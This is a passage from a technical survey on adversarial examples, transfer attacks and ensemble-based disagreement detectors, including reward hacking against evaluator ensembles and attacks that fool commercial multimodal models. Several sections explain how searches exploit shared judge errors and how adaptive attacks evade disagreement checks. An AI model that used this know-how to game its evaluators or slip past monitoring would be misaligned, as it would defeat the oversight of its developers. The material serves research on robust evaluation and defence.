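When a stronger model is used in place of true values, its errors look exactly like an error shared by every ensemble member. In a simulation in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, the true variance of ē was 0.625, but comparison with one noisy reference gave an estimate of 1.63. Taking the covariance between the errors measured against two references gave 0.62. This correction works only if the two references' errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's, which is hard to establish for models trained on similar data.

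### How much of the error a search can exploit

Best-of-K search draws K candidates and keeps the one with the highest average score. A candidate can win because its true value is high or because the error in its average score, ē, is high, so the winner's score tends to be too high even if ē averages zero over all candidates. The overstatement can't exceed the largest ē among the K candidates.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* bounds that largest error by assuming that very large values of ē are no more common than under a Gaussian distribution with variance v. More precisely, the expected value of exp(λē) is at most exp(λ²v/2) for every λ. If ē is Gaussian, v is simply its variance. The proof is short:

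1. For any λ > 0, the exponential of λ times the expected maximum is no larger than the expected value of exp(λ · maximum), because the exponential function is convex.
2. The exponential of the maximum is at most the sum of all K exponentials, so its expected value is at most K · exp(λ²v/2).
3. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ shows that the expected maximum is at most (log K)/λ + λv/2.
4. This is smallest when λ = √(2 log K / v), which gives

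expected overstatement ≤ √(2v log K)

Here log is the natural logarithm. The candidates don't have to be independent. For σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, with Gaussian errors, the results are:

| Members | Variance of the average's error | Expected disagreement | Bound at K = 32 | Bound at K = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 2.63 | 5.26 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 2.08 | 4.16 |
| Unlimited | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.86 | 3.72 |

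The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates, only doubling when they increase from 32 to a million. Adding ensemble members doesn't help much either, since replacing four members with an unlimited number lowers the bound by about 11%.

The actual overstatement is smaller than the bound because a candidate's true value also helps it win. In the preprint's simulations of 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and K, with Gaussian errors and K up to 32, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound. In the four-member example, if the true values are also Gaussian with variance 1, the winner's score is on average about 1.0 too high at K = 32 and 2.4 too high at K = 1,000,000. The simulations confirm the mathematics under their own assumptions, but the preprint's separate tests on real judges don't establish that the judges' errors meet those assumptions.

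### What selection does to disagreement

Under simple assumptions, such an inflated winner shows no unusual disagreement. The assumptions are that the errors are jointly Gaussian and independent of the true value, the candidates are independent draws, and the members are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any two leaves the error distribution unchanged.

Because the members' errors are exchangeable, their mean ē has the same covariance with each of them. These covariances average to the variance of ē, so each one must equal it. The covariance between ē and each deviation eₘ − ē is therefore zero, so ē is independent of the deviations if the errors are jointly Gaussian. Best-of-K selection depends only on q + ē, and disagreement depends only on the deviations, so the winner's disagreement has the same distribution as a randomly chosen candidate's.

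In the four-member example, the expected disagreement stays at 0.375 no matter how large K is. A threshold that rejects 5% of ordinary candidates will also reject the winner 5% of the time, even when the winner is chosen from a million candidates and its score is too high by 2.4 on average.

The result changes if errors are larger on some inputs than on others. Suppose 1% of candidates are unfamiliar, and every member's errors on them are three times as large as on the rest. Their expected disagreement is nine times as large, at 3.375. The winner of 32 candidates is unfamiliar about 5% of the time, and the winner of a million almost always is. The threshold that rejects 5% of familiar candidates flags about 83% of the million-candidate winners, whose scores are on average about 8.4 too high. Here the search selects inputs on which all the members make large errors, and their independent errors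 are large enough to show up as disagreement.

This warning is weaker against a searcher who knows the threshold and skips every flagged candidate. About 1,700 of the 10,000 unfamiliar candidates pass the test, and the best of these still scores about 7.4 too high on average. Among unfamiliar candidates, disagreement is again independent of ē, so removing those with high disagreement doesn't selectively remove those with high ē.

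### What changes under gradient search

Best-of-K search picks from candidates drawn from a fixed distribution, whereas gradient search constructs its own input and can produce inputs that random draws almost never would. On such inputs, σ² and ρ may differ from the values a developer measured on ordinary inputs.

The condition that errors average zero also fails. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* extends its bound to searches that choose each candidate after seeing earlier scores, but only if each new candidate's error still averages zero given everything seen so far and satisfies the same tail bound. The gradient of the average score is the gradient of the true value plus the gradient of the average error ē, so a gradient step tends to increase both. Near a natural image, small changes usually leave the correct answer unchanged, so almost all of the gradient comes from the error.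 The preprint acknowledges that repeated training against the same judges can break its condition.

The number of candidates is a poor measure of the strength of a gradient search. If the error changes linearly around an image with 3,072 pixel values, one step along the error's gradient raises the error more than ten times as much as the best of a million random steps of the same length. The slow growth of √(2v log K) with the number of candidates K therefore does not protect against a gradient step.

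The independence of ē and disagreement may also fail. The members' scores may diverge along the search path, or a disagreement penalty may pull them together. The identification limit still applies because it holds for each input separately, regardless of how the searcher found it.

### Why a reliable detector would give a robust classifier

Tramèr (2022) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector reliable within distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust within ε/2. For attacks within a fixed perturbation budget, this result is another reason to doubt strong claims about disagreement tests, and it requires no assumptions about the distribution of errors.

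A detector here is a classifier that can also reject an input, such as an ensemble with a disagreement threshold. The detector is reliable within ε on a natural input x if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives that label or rejects.

Tramèr's classifier handles an input x̂, which an attacker may have changed, as follows:

1. If the detector accepts x̂, output its label.
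2. Otherwise, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose the attacker moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search will find an accepted input, because the detector accepts x, which is within ε/2 of x̂. Any accepted input x′ that the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, and therefore within ε of x, where the detector is reliable, so its label for x′ is correct. The classifier therefore labels x̂ correctly, and its accuracy under attacks of size ε/2 is at least the detector's reliability rate at ε.

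The search in step 2 is far too slow to run exactly on a neural network, but it uses the detector unchanged and needs no more training data. Tramèr considers this significant because a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. His evidence is that training on attacked images already gives 100% robust accuracy on the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs. He concedes that nobody knows whether unlimited computation at prediction time could make up for the missing data.

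The reverse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust within ε/2, a slow detector can reject any input within ε/2 of another that the classifier labels differently. If an attacker moves x to x̂, a distance of at most ε, their midpoint is within ε/2 of x, so the classifier labels it correctly. The midpoint is also within ε/2 of x̂, so the detector rejects x̂ unless the classifier labels it correctly too. Apart from computing time, detection is therefore as hard as classification at half the distance.

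Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For each one, he added up the reported rates of false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary mistakes to get a lower bound on the claimed reliability, then compared that with the reliability of the best known classifier at half the distance. Twelve of the 14 claims implied a classifier better than any known at the time. For example, a 2019 detector had a claimed reliability of at least 75% on CIFAR-10 within a straight-line distance of 2.9, while the best classifier reached only 30% at 1.45.

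Some of these claims remain implausible despite progress since then. A 2018 detector was claimed to reach at least 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attack could change each pixel by 20/255, which implies a classifier with 81% accuracy at 10/255. The best classifier listed in Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) reaches 75.28% at the easier budget of 8/255. By the same kind of comparison, at least four of the twelve claims imply classifiers that would still beat the best ones listed, although the list contains no model newer than 2024. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that people also mislabeled many of the attacked images that defeated its best classifier. If no classifier can correctly label such images at 8/255, Tramèr's theorem implies that no detector can be reliable on the original images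 against changes of up to 16/255.

Tramèr's main explanation for the implausible claims is that most developers tested their detectors only on fixed attacks, which were not designed to avoid detection. Other researchers later broke several of these detectors with stronger attacks. One of the twelve, published by Feinman and colleagues in 2017, uses disagreement among dropout samples as one of its two signals. Its claim exceeded the best classifier's accuracy by a smaller margin, 43% against 36%. The theorem doesn't prove that any particular disagreement test fails, but a claim that one catches nearly all attacks within ε needs as much evidence as a claim to have built a classifier robust within ε/2.

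The theorem assumes the detector stays fixed while the attacker searches. Rejectron avoids this limit by using the test inputs to determine what to reject. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) report that Rejectron's approach performed poorly with deep networks under strong attacks. Their own method also uses the unlabeled test inputs, and reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, counting the rejection of an attacked image as a success. Tramèr's reverse construction, applied to a classifier that was already available at 4/255, would yield a slow, fixed detector that scores higher, at roughly 79%. Their method is therefore practical, but the result does not yet show an advantage over what fixed detectors could achieve in principle.

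Tramèr's theorem also requires a natural input whose correct label stays the same under every perturbation within the budget. A search for a new molecule or a high-scoring text has no such starting point, so the theorem does not apply to it.

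## Experiments on whether perturbations carry over between models

Most experiments use transfer to test whether trained networks share errors that an optimizer can exploit. The experimenter optimizes an input against one or more networks, then gives it unchanged to a held-out network. The transfer rate is the fraction of these inputs on which the attack also succeeds against the held-out network. A high rate suggests that an attack on some members of an ensemble would fool the others too.

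An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the network gives the wrong label the attacker chose. The difference matters for ensembles because members can all be wrong and still disagree by giving different wrong labels.

### Early experiments

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and found that they transfer. Images made to fool one network often fooled another with a different architecture, or one trained on a different part of the dataset. So the errors could not all be due to one network's random weights or training images.

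*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) tested large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. Untargeted examples transferred easily, but targeted ones almost never produced the chosen label on another network. Optimizing targeted examples against the average of several networks' predicted probabilities, as in the three-member example, made them transfer much more often.

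*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) estimated that the adversarial perturbations around an input span a space of about 25 dimensions, and found that two networks share a significant part of this space. An attacker can therefore choose from many perturbations that fool both networks, so blocking a single shared direction would not be enough.

### Why different networks make the same errors

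Perturbations may carry over between models because networks learn the same fragile features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) perturbed training images so that a network gave each one a randomly chosen label, then replaced the correct labels with the chosen ones. To a person, nearly all the new labels were wrong. Yet a new network trained on this set classified ordinary test images far better than chance. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help predict labels in real images, although people don't notice them and a small change can alter them. Any network trained on similar data is likely to learn these patterns, so altering them can cause several networks to make the same error.

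Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples do not transfer between networks. Each step of his attack pushed one network towards a wrong label and an ensemble of similar networks towards the correct one. The resulting images fooled only the first network. When he repeated the relabeling experiment with them, the new network learned almost nothing about real images. Perturbations can therefore exploit either features that networks share or a quirk of one network. An ensemble's members would disagree about the second kind, but an attack on the ensemble's average gains little from a quirk that affects only one member.

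A second explanation concerns gradients. If the loss gradients of two networks point in similar directions, a step that raises one network's loss also raises the other's. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports this cosine during attacks on ImageNet networks. The average between two attacked networks was only 0.0062 in an attack on three networks and 0.0055 in an attack on four.

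Such a small overlap can still matter if the attack averages many gradients. Suppose that all the gradients have the same length and that any two have cosine c. The cosine between the average of M gradients and the gradient of a held-out network is then

c · √M / √(1 + (M − 1)c)

With c = 0.0055, this is 0.011 for four attacked networks and 0.023 for twenty, and it cannot exceed √c, or 0.074. Averaging cancels the parts of the gradients that are specific to one network and keeps the part they share. Averaging over successive steps or slightly different images may have a similar effect.

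In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) report benchmark results that fit this account. They attacked ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. Plain gradient steps fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images, but those images fooled Inception-v3, another convolutional network, only 17.7% of the time. Adding momentum, a running average of past gradients, raised the transfer rate to 37.4%. The best gradient method, which looks for perturbations that also work on nearby images, reached 91.4%. All three methods fooled ResNet-50 at least 99% of the time, so success on the attacked network is a poor predictor of transfer.

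The two explanations are compatible. If networks learn some of the same fragile features, their gradients will have a small part in common, and a good attack can isolate it.

### Attacking more networks at once

Yang and colleagues also tested how transfer depends on the number of attacked networks. They had 20 convolutional networks available to attack. The eight held-out targets were two convolutional networks, two vision transformers and four defended systems. (A vision transformer splits an image into patches and learns which patches to combine.) They used 1,000 images that all the networks classified correctly, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten attack steps with momentum. The table gives the untargeted success rates in percent.

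| Networks attacked | Inception-v4 | ResNet-v2-152 | ViT (transformer) | Swin (transformer) | Average of all eight targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 4 at every step | 89.7 | 91.2 | 54.7 | 52.0 | 72.6 |
| A random 4 of the 20 at each step | 97.7 | 97.4 | 77.3 | 78.6 | 88.4 |
| All 20 at every step | 99.3 | 98.9 | 85.5 | 87.4 | 93.2 |

The attack on all 20 networks fooled both transformers on more than 85% of images, although none of the 20 was a transformer. Attacking a new set of four at each step achieved much of this gain with no more computation than attacking the same four throughout. An attacker with modest computing power can therefore exploit a large collection of public networks.

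Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, fitted a formula to the relation. They ran targeted attacks on between 1 and 64 classifiers with a budget of 8/255, trying to turn 100 photographs into a cat, car, ship, deer or bird. They then tested the results on seven held-out classifiers. The share that received the chosen label followed

success rate = α · log T + C

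where T is the number of attacked classifiers. Every doubling of T therefore adds the same number of percentage points. If success were 20% with one attacked classifier and 50% with 64, for example, each of the six doublings would add 5 points. The slope α was the same for held-out models of the same architecture, while C also varied with training settings and the chosen label. The mean squared errors of the fits correspond to typical misses of about 5 to 6 percentage points. The formula must fail eventually, since no success rate can exceed 100%.

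Untargeted attacks followed the same pattern, but Liu and colleagues had to cut the budget to 2/255 to see it. With larger budgets, success quickly approached 100% and left no room for improvement.

Liu and colleagues treat the attacked models as training data and the held-out models as test data. If all the models were independent draws from one distribution, the loss that the attack optimizes, averaged over that distribution, would approach the best achievable value at a rate of 1/T. A held-out model from the same distribution would then offer less protection as T grows. Public ImageNet classifiers aren't independent draws, as the researchers acknowledge, so the theory doesn't explain the logarithmic formula.

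They also found that with plain averaging, the attacked models' gradients cancelled, so the combined gradient shrank towards zero as they added models. They recommend methods that reduce this cancellation, but such methods aren't always necessary, because Yang and colleagues reached their 93.2% by simply averaging the outputs of 20 networks.

Liu and colleagues applied the same idea to commercial language models that accept images. They optimized photographs against 12 versions of CLIP, then asked each commercial model to describe the result. At a budget of 16/255, GPT-4o mentioned the chosen object in 52% of its descriptions when the object was a car and in 99% when it was a cat. The rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 42% and 91%. Both models date from 2024. Mentioning an object is a weaker result than mistaking the whole image for it. A stricter test, which also required that the description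 not mention noise or poor image quality, gave success rates about 10% lower at 8/255.

As the number of attacked classifiers grew, the perturbations began to look like the chosen object. With 64 classifiers and a very large budget of 64/255, they contained recognizable fur, tires and antlers. This supports the shared-features explanation. But as the budget grows, it also becomes less clear that the models are wrong to agree, because a photograph with visible antlers contains some evidence of a deer.

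### Dividing transfer into shared error and disagreement

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, analyze how far an attack falls short of the most transferable one. For an input x with correct label y, they define the transferability error as the highest expected loss that any input within the budget could cause, minus the expected loss that x causes. The expectation is over all the models that training might have produced. For squared loss, this gives

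transferability error = highest possible expected loss − (f̄(x) − y)² − variance of f(x)

where f̄(x) is the average prediction. The second term on the right, which Yao and colleagues call vulnerability, is the error of the average. The last term is the disagreement. This is the earlier identity for squared errors, applied to a whole distribution of models.

The formula suggests that disagreement helps an attack transfer only if success is measured by the loss. More disagreement can raise the average loss while reducing the number of models that the attack fools. Suppose the correct label is +1 and a negative score means a wrong answer. If two models both score −1, their average loss is 4 and both are wrong. If they score −3 and +1, the average prediction is still −1 and the average loss rises to 8, but only one model is wrong.

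Yao and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the transferability error, which falls as the number of attacked models grows and rises when those models depend more on one another. They tested the decomposition with 54 small networks, combining six architectures, three kinds of training data transformation and three strengths of weight decay. They used a separately trained ResNet-18 as the held-out model. During 20-step attacks on three image datasets, the variance among the attacked networks was only about a tenth of the loss. When they increased the number of attacked networks to 18, the variance on CIFAR-10 was about a hundredth of the vulnerability term, so the average loss accounted for nearly all the error.

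This doesn't prove that a disagreement test would miss the attacks, because Yao and colleagues did not apply a threshold. On the two simpler datasets, the variance rose early in the attack and fell later. They also measured the variance only in each network's score for the correct class. If three networks each give a probability of 1 to a different wrong class, all three give the correct class a probability of 0, so the variance is zero, but the entropy-based disagreement is 1.58 bits, the highest possible for three networks.

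### Current transfer rates

Wang and colleagues tested more than a hundred published attack methods on the same 1,000 images, with a budget of 16/255. Most of the attacks used only ResNet-50. The plain gradient attack fooled the three other convolutional networks 29% of the time on average, and the four transformers 12% of the time. The strongest untargeted attack, which varies both the image and the attacked network during the search, reached 98.7% and 94.8%. (These rates count every wrong label, including any that a network would have given without the attack.)

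Attacking all four convolutional networks together also improved transfer to the transformers. An attack with momentum on ResNet-50 alone fooled the transformers 23% of the time on average. The basic joint attack on all four raised this to 54%, while fooling each attacked network on at least 99.4% of images. ViT was the hardest to fool, at 32%. Another method, which samples the networks it attacks from a Bayesian posterior, raised the transformer average to 71%.

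The gap between convolutional networks and transformers depends on the direction of transfer. When Wang and colleagues attacked ViT instead, a method designed for transformers fooled the four convolutional networks and the three other transformers equally often, 69% of the time. So a different architecture doesn't by itself protect a network. A developer who wants a held-out model to check optimized inputs should choose one based on its measured resistance to transferred attacks.

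These rates also bound how often the four held-out transformers are all wrong. Under the basic joint attack, ViT is wrong on at most 32% of images, so at least one transformer gives the correct label on at least 68%. Under the strongest attack on ResNet-50, the four transformers gave the correct label on 9.4%, 4.7%, 2.9% and 3.7% of images. At least one was therefore correct on at most 20.7% of images, the sum of these rates, and all four were wrong on at least 79.3%. On those images, a check could succeed only if the models gave different wrong labels.

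### How few inputs can fool a pool of models

*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of whether the same few perturbations account for most of the failures, which a transfer rate doesn't show. For one original input and a pool of M models, the measure is based on the smallest set of perturbed versions such that at least a chosen share of the models each fail on at least one of them. The systemic adversarial robustness is the size of this set divided by M. In a pool of 20 models, the value is 1/20, or 0.05, if a single input fools them all, and 1 if each model needs an input of its own.

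Finding the smallest set exactly is NP-hard, so they use a greedy search:

1. Attack all the models jointly and record which ones fail.
2. Remove those models and attack the rest jointly.
3. Repeat until enough models have failed.

The result can't be lower than the true value, but it can be higher, either because an attack missed a better input or because the greedy choices were inefficient. For a target of 17 out of 20 models, greedy choice could make the result up to 3.8 times the true value even if every joint attack were perfect.

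Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues built three pools of 20 classifiers for MNIST digits:

- **Low diversity.** The networks had one architecture and the same training data, and differed only in their random initial weights, like a standard deep ensemble.
- **Medium diversity.** The architecture stayed the same, but the training samples, image transformations and weight decay varied.
- **High diversity.** The architecture varied too, with 16 convolutional networks and 4 simpler ones.

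At a perturbation budget of 0.05 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1), fooling the high-diversity pool took substantially more distinct inputs than fooling either of the others, and this advantage persisted at larger budgets. Diversity may not be the whole reason, because this pool was also more accurate, at 99.2% against 98.0% and 98.3%. If its members were harder to fool individually, the number of inputs needed would rise even if they shared weaknesses as much as the models in the other pools did. The experiment also counted a model as fooled whenever its label changed, even if the new label differed from the other models' labels.

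A second experiment gives better evidence about shared training. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 as a teacher, used it to label 240,000 further digit images, and continued training the high-diversity pool on those labels, which is a form of distillation. Fooling 85% of the pool then took substantially fewer distinct inputs, although how easy each model was to fool on its own did not noticeably change. Different architectures therefore provide less protection when the models learn from the same labels.

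They found a similar pattern in language models. They counted a model as failing if a classifier judged its response to a harmful request to be harmful. They continued training two pools on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, then on traces from Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the mean, over 100 requests, of the number of distinct inputs needed to make every model in a pool fail.

| Pool | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 traces | After Claude Opus traces as well |
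|---|---|---|---|
| 6 models | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| 8 models | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

In a third pool, of ten small models, training on DeepSeek-R1 traces lowered systemic robustness at 85% coverage by 15.0%, while individual robustness fell by 5.3%. So the models became easier to attack together as well as individually. But the six models in the first pool started without safety training, and the new training may have changed how they respond to harmful requests in general. Two harmful responses can also be quite different, so these results don't measure whether models agree on one answer.

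### Whether the models give the same wrong answer

To defeat a disagreement test, an attacker needs the models to agree on a wrong label. Targeted transfer is a closer measure of this than untargeted transfer, because an attack succeeds only when the model gives the wrong label the attacker chose. Wang and colleagues tested several methods in both targeted and untargeted forms. The table shows success rates in percent for attacks crafted on ResNet-50, averaged over the three other convolutional networks and the four transformers. The untargeted attacks ran for 10 steps and the targeted ones for 300.

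| Change made during the search | Untargeted, convolutional | Untargeted, transformers | Targeted, convolutional | Targeted, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned combination of image transformations | 93.3 | 79.6 | 82.8 | 73.7 |
| Shuffling and rotating blocks of the image | 94.4 | 77.1 | 22.7 | 30.1 |
| Warping the image | 96.9 | 70.5 | 19.2 | 30.9 |
| Varying both the image and the network | 98.7 | 94.8 | 24.3 | 23.2 |

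The method in the last row, the strongest untargeted attack, made all four transformers wrong on at least 79.3% of images. When the attack was targeted, ViT gave the chosen label on only 13.0% of images, so all four transformers gave that label on at most 13.0%. The learned combination of transformations did far better, but ViT still gave the chosen label on only 41.5% of images, so at least one transformer gave another label on at least 58.5%.

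A joint targeted attack can make some networks agree almost perfectly while barely transferring to others. In the basic version, ResNet-50, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 gave the attacker's chosen label on 99.7%, 99.7% and 98.9% of images, so all three agreed on it for at least 98.3% of images. Comparing their labels would almost never have flagged the attack. Each of the four transformers gave the chosen label on at most 0.9% of images, so adding any one of them to the ensemble would have revealed the attack.

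Even the targeted results record only the label with the highest probability. Suppose there are two possible labels, and one member gives the target label a probability of 51% while another gives it 99%. The attack counts as a success on both, but their disagreement is 0.27 bits, which might exceed a threshold set on ordinary images. An attacker could remove this difference by adding a disagreement penalty, which the attacks in these experiments did not include.

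A held-out model also becomes somewhat less useful if a developer uses its scores to choose among optimized inputs, because best-of-K selection then favors inputs that the held-out model misjudges too.

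## Attacks on ensembles trained to be diverse

The networks in the transfer experiments differed in architecture, data or random seed, but nobody had trained them to differ in ways that would hinder an attack. A developer can train for such differences by adding a term to the training objective that rewards them. Since 2017, researchers have tried to make members differ in their outputs on noise, in the classes they recognize, in the probabilities they give to wrong classes, and in their gradients. Most claimed that the ensemble would label more attacked images correctly, and some also claimed that disagreement would expose the attack. The two claims need separate tests because members that are all wrong can still disagree.

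### Disagreement on random noise

Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, trained five networks together to classify clean images correctly and disagree on noisy ones. For each training image x, they made a copy x̃ by adding a small random amount to every pixel, and minimized

average loss of the members on x + λ · average agreement of the members on x̃

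The agreement between two members is the dot product of their probability vectors. It is 1 if both are certain of the same class and 0 if they are certain of different classes. Training penalizes this agreement even when both members give a noisy image its correct label, which pushes them to draw different boundaries between classes.

Each member ranks the classes, giving 0 to its first choice, 1 to its second, and so on. The ensemble's disagreement is the lowest total rank that any class receives. On CIFAR-10, Bagnall and colleagues flagged inputs with disagreement above 5. This threshold is lenient, since an input on which five members had five different first choices would pass if they all ranked the same class second. Even so, the test flagged 4.6% of clean images and 39.2% of images with harmless random noise.

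They then attacked the ensemble with full access to its members, using PGD with a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255) and no random starting point. In some runs they added the agreement term to the attack's objective. The last column below is calculated from their detection rates and the ensemble's accuracy on the images it accepted.

| Weight on agreement in the attack | Attacked images flagged | Accepted with a wrong label |
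|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.8% | 50.2% |
| 0.27 | 27.1% | 49.4% |
| 1 | 7.9% | 37.4% |

Adding the agreement term lowered the detection rate but didn't let more wrong labels pass the test. With a weight of 1, the ensemble still labeled 57% of the attacked images correctly, which means much of the agreement was on the correct label. The defense worked better on MNIST, where 91.3% of the attacked images it accepted at the same weight had the correct label.

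Larger perturbations were much more effective. One attack was designed without knowledge of the defense, but to produce a wrong label by a wide margin. It cut accuracy to 9.6% while the test flagged only 7.0% of images, so at least 83% passed with a wrong label. The average straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images was 3.3, which Bagnall and colleagues considered very high.

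### Specialists for subsets of classes

Abbasi and Gagné (2017), in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*, noticed that attacks on images of one class tend to produce only a few wrong labels. For each of ten classes, they trained one network on the labels that attacks most often produced (enough to cover 80% of the errors) and another on all the remaining classes, using the ordinary loss on each subset. They also trained a generalist on all ten classes, for a total of 21 networks.

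Only ten specialists and the generalist can choose any given class, so it can receive at most 11 votes. If a class gets all 11, the ensemble averages the predictions of those 11 networks. Otherwise it averages all 21, which limits each class's probability to 11/21, or about 52%, because the other ten networks cannot choose it. Abbasi and Gagné found that rejecting inputs with a top probability below 50% removed most of the attacked images that the ensemble misclassified.

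Their attacks came from a separate network and made no attempt to win all 11 votes. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, designed an attack that did. For a randomly chosen wrong class, they minimized

(distance from the original image)² + c · (sum of penalties for the 11 networks that can choose the target class)

where each penalty falls as its network moves towards that class. They sampled 100 MNIST test images and attacked the ones that the ensemble classified correctly. For every one of these, they found an input that received all 11 votes for the wrong class. Counting votes could not expose such an input, because a perfectly classified digit gets the same 11 votes.

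The average distance was 2.50, equivalent to turning about six pixels from black to white. This was 81.2% more than the 1.38 needed to attack a single classifier, so the specialists made the search harder. Some of the increase may come from having to reach a chosen class, because the single-classifier figure appears to come from untargeted attacks. When the target was a class that attacks commonly produced, the average distance was only 1.86.

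*Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble* (2020) again uses specialists, but with a simpler voting rule. It claims that attacks with full access succeed considerably less often against this ensemble than against a single network or an ordinary ensemble. This is compatible with the earlier result because He and colleagues set no limit on how much their attack could change an input, and it had to make larger changes to succeed.

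He and colleagues also attacked feature squeezing, a defense that produces disagreement from a single network by having it classify the original image, a copy with fewer color levels and a smoothed copy. The defense flags the image if any two of the three probability vectors differ by more than a threshold. An evaluation with fixed attacks had reported detection accuracy of 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10 for a version that used only the original image and the smoothed copy. He and colleagues optimized against those two together and kept only inputs for which the differences among all three vectors stayed below the threshold. They succeeded on every image in both datasets.

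On CIFAR-10, the average difference was 0.168 for the attacked images and 0.225 for the originals. The attacked images therefore looked safer than the originals, although discarding results above the threshold accounts for some of the gap. The defense still forced the attacker to change the images more, raising the average distance from 0.214 to 0.601 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.38 to 4.76 on MNIST.

### Different probabilities for the wrong classes

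If members give different labels to ordinary images, some of them must be wrong. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, avoided this cost by letting the members agree on the correct class and rewarding them for differing on the rest. They called the method adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) training. It minimizes

sum of the members' losses − α · entropy of the average prediction − β · log(diversity)

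Each member's probabilities for the wrong classes are rescaled to a vector of length 1, and the diversity is the determinant of the matrix of dot products between these vectors. For two members this is 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between their vectors, so it is 0 if the vectors are identical and 1 if they are perpendicular. Without the entropy term, the loss would drive the probabilities of all the wrong classes to zero, leaving nothing to diversify.

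Pang and colleagues prove what the best solution is if the networks can represent any function. With three members, ten classes and their setting of α = 2, each member gives a probability of about 59% to the correct class, about 14% to each of three wrong classes, and zero to the other six. No two members share a wrong class. The entropy-based disagreement on an ordinary training image is about 0.65 bits. An attack that made all three members confident in the same wrong class would lower it to nearly zero. So training for diversity can worsen a test that flags high disagreement, by raising disagreement on inputs the test should accept.

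The claimed gains in accuracy under attack were large. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.01 (about 2.5/255), PGD left an ordinary ensemble of three networks with 23.4% accuracy and the ADP ensemble with 48.4%. At 0.02 the figures were 6.6% and 30.4%. Accuracy on clean images also improved slightly, from 93.22% to 93.44%.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked the trained networks that Pang and colleagues had released and reduced the 48.4% to 0% at the same budget. The attacks in the first evaluation had stopped too early. They took ten steps of ε/10 each, so they could move a pixel by at most ε. PGD starts from a random point, and a pixel that starts at one edge of the budget needs to move 2ε to reach the other.

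Tripling the step size lowered accuracy to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 lowered it to 20%, and 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Making three attempts per image lowered it to 7%. For the images that were still classified correctly, Tramèr and colleagues used a different kind of attack, which starts from a heavily altered, misclassified image and moves along the boundary between right and wrong labels towards the original. Repeating this attack a few times lowered accuracy to 0%.

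One of the original results gave reason to doubt ADP's reported robustness. Under one attack at a budget of 0.02, ADP alone kept 31.0% accuracy, while an ensemble with adversarial training (training on attacked images) kept 27.8%. A method that never used attacked images was unlikely to beat adversarial training, the one approach that had repeatedly survived stronger attacks.

Pang and colleagues also used their diversity measure as a detection score and reported that it separated 1,000 ordinary images from 1,000 attacked ones. They used standard attacks whose objectives did not include the score. Tramèr and colleagues tested only the ensemble's accuracy, so no adaptive test has supported or directly refuted the detection claim.

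Tramèr and colleagues broke two other ensemble defenses in the same work. One gives each member its own yes-or-no task, such as separating a random half of the classes from the other half, and reads the members' answers as a code for the class. Its claimed accuracy of 57% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell to under 5% once the attack bypassed some numerically unstable operations. The other takes a majority vote among three networks that store their weights and activations at different precisions. An attack on the networks' average probabilities reduced its accuracy to 1.5% at 8/255. The attack on the code-based ensemble does not show whether it would be more robust with a disagreement test that rejected every input on which the members' answers don't exactly match a class's code. Tramèr and colleagues leave that question as an exercise for the reader.

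### Gradients that point in different directions

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, tried to reduce transfer between members by training their loss gradients to point in different directions. They minimized

average loss + λ · log Σ exp(cosine between the gradients of members a and b)

where the sum covers every pair of members. The most closely aligned pair contributes most, so the term is a smooth substitute for the largest cosine.

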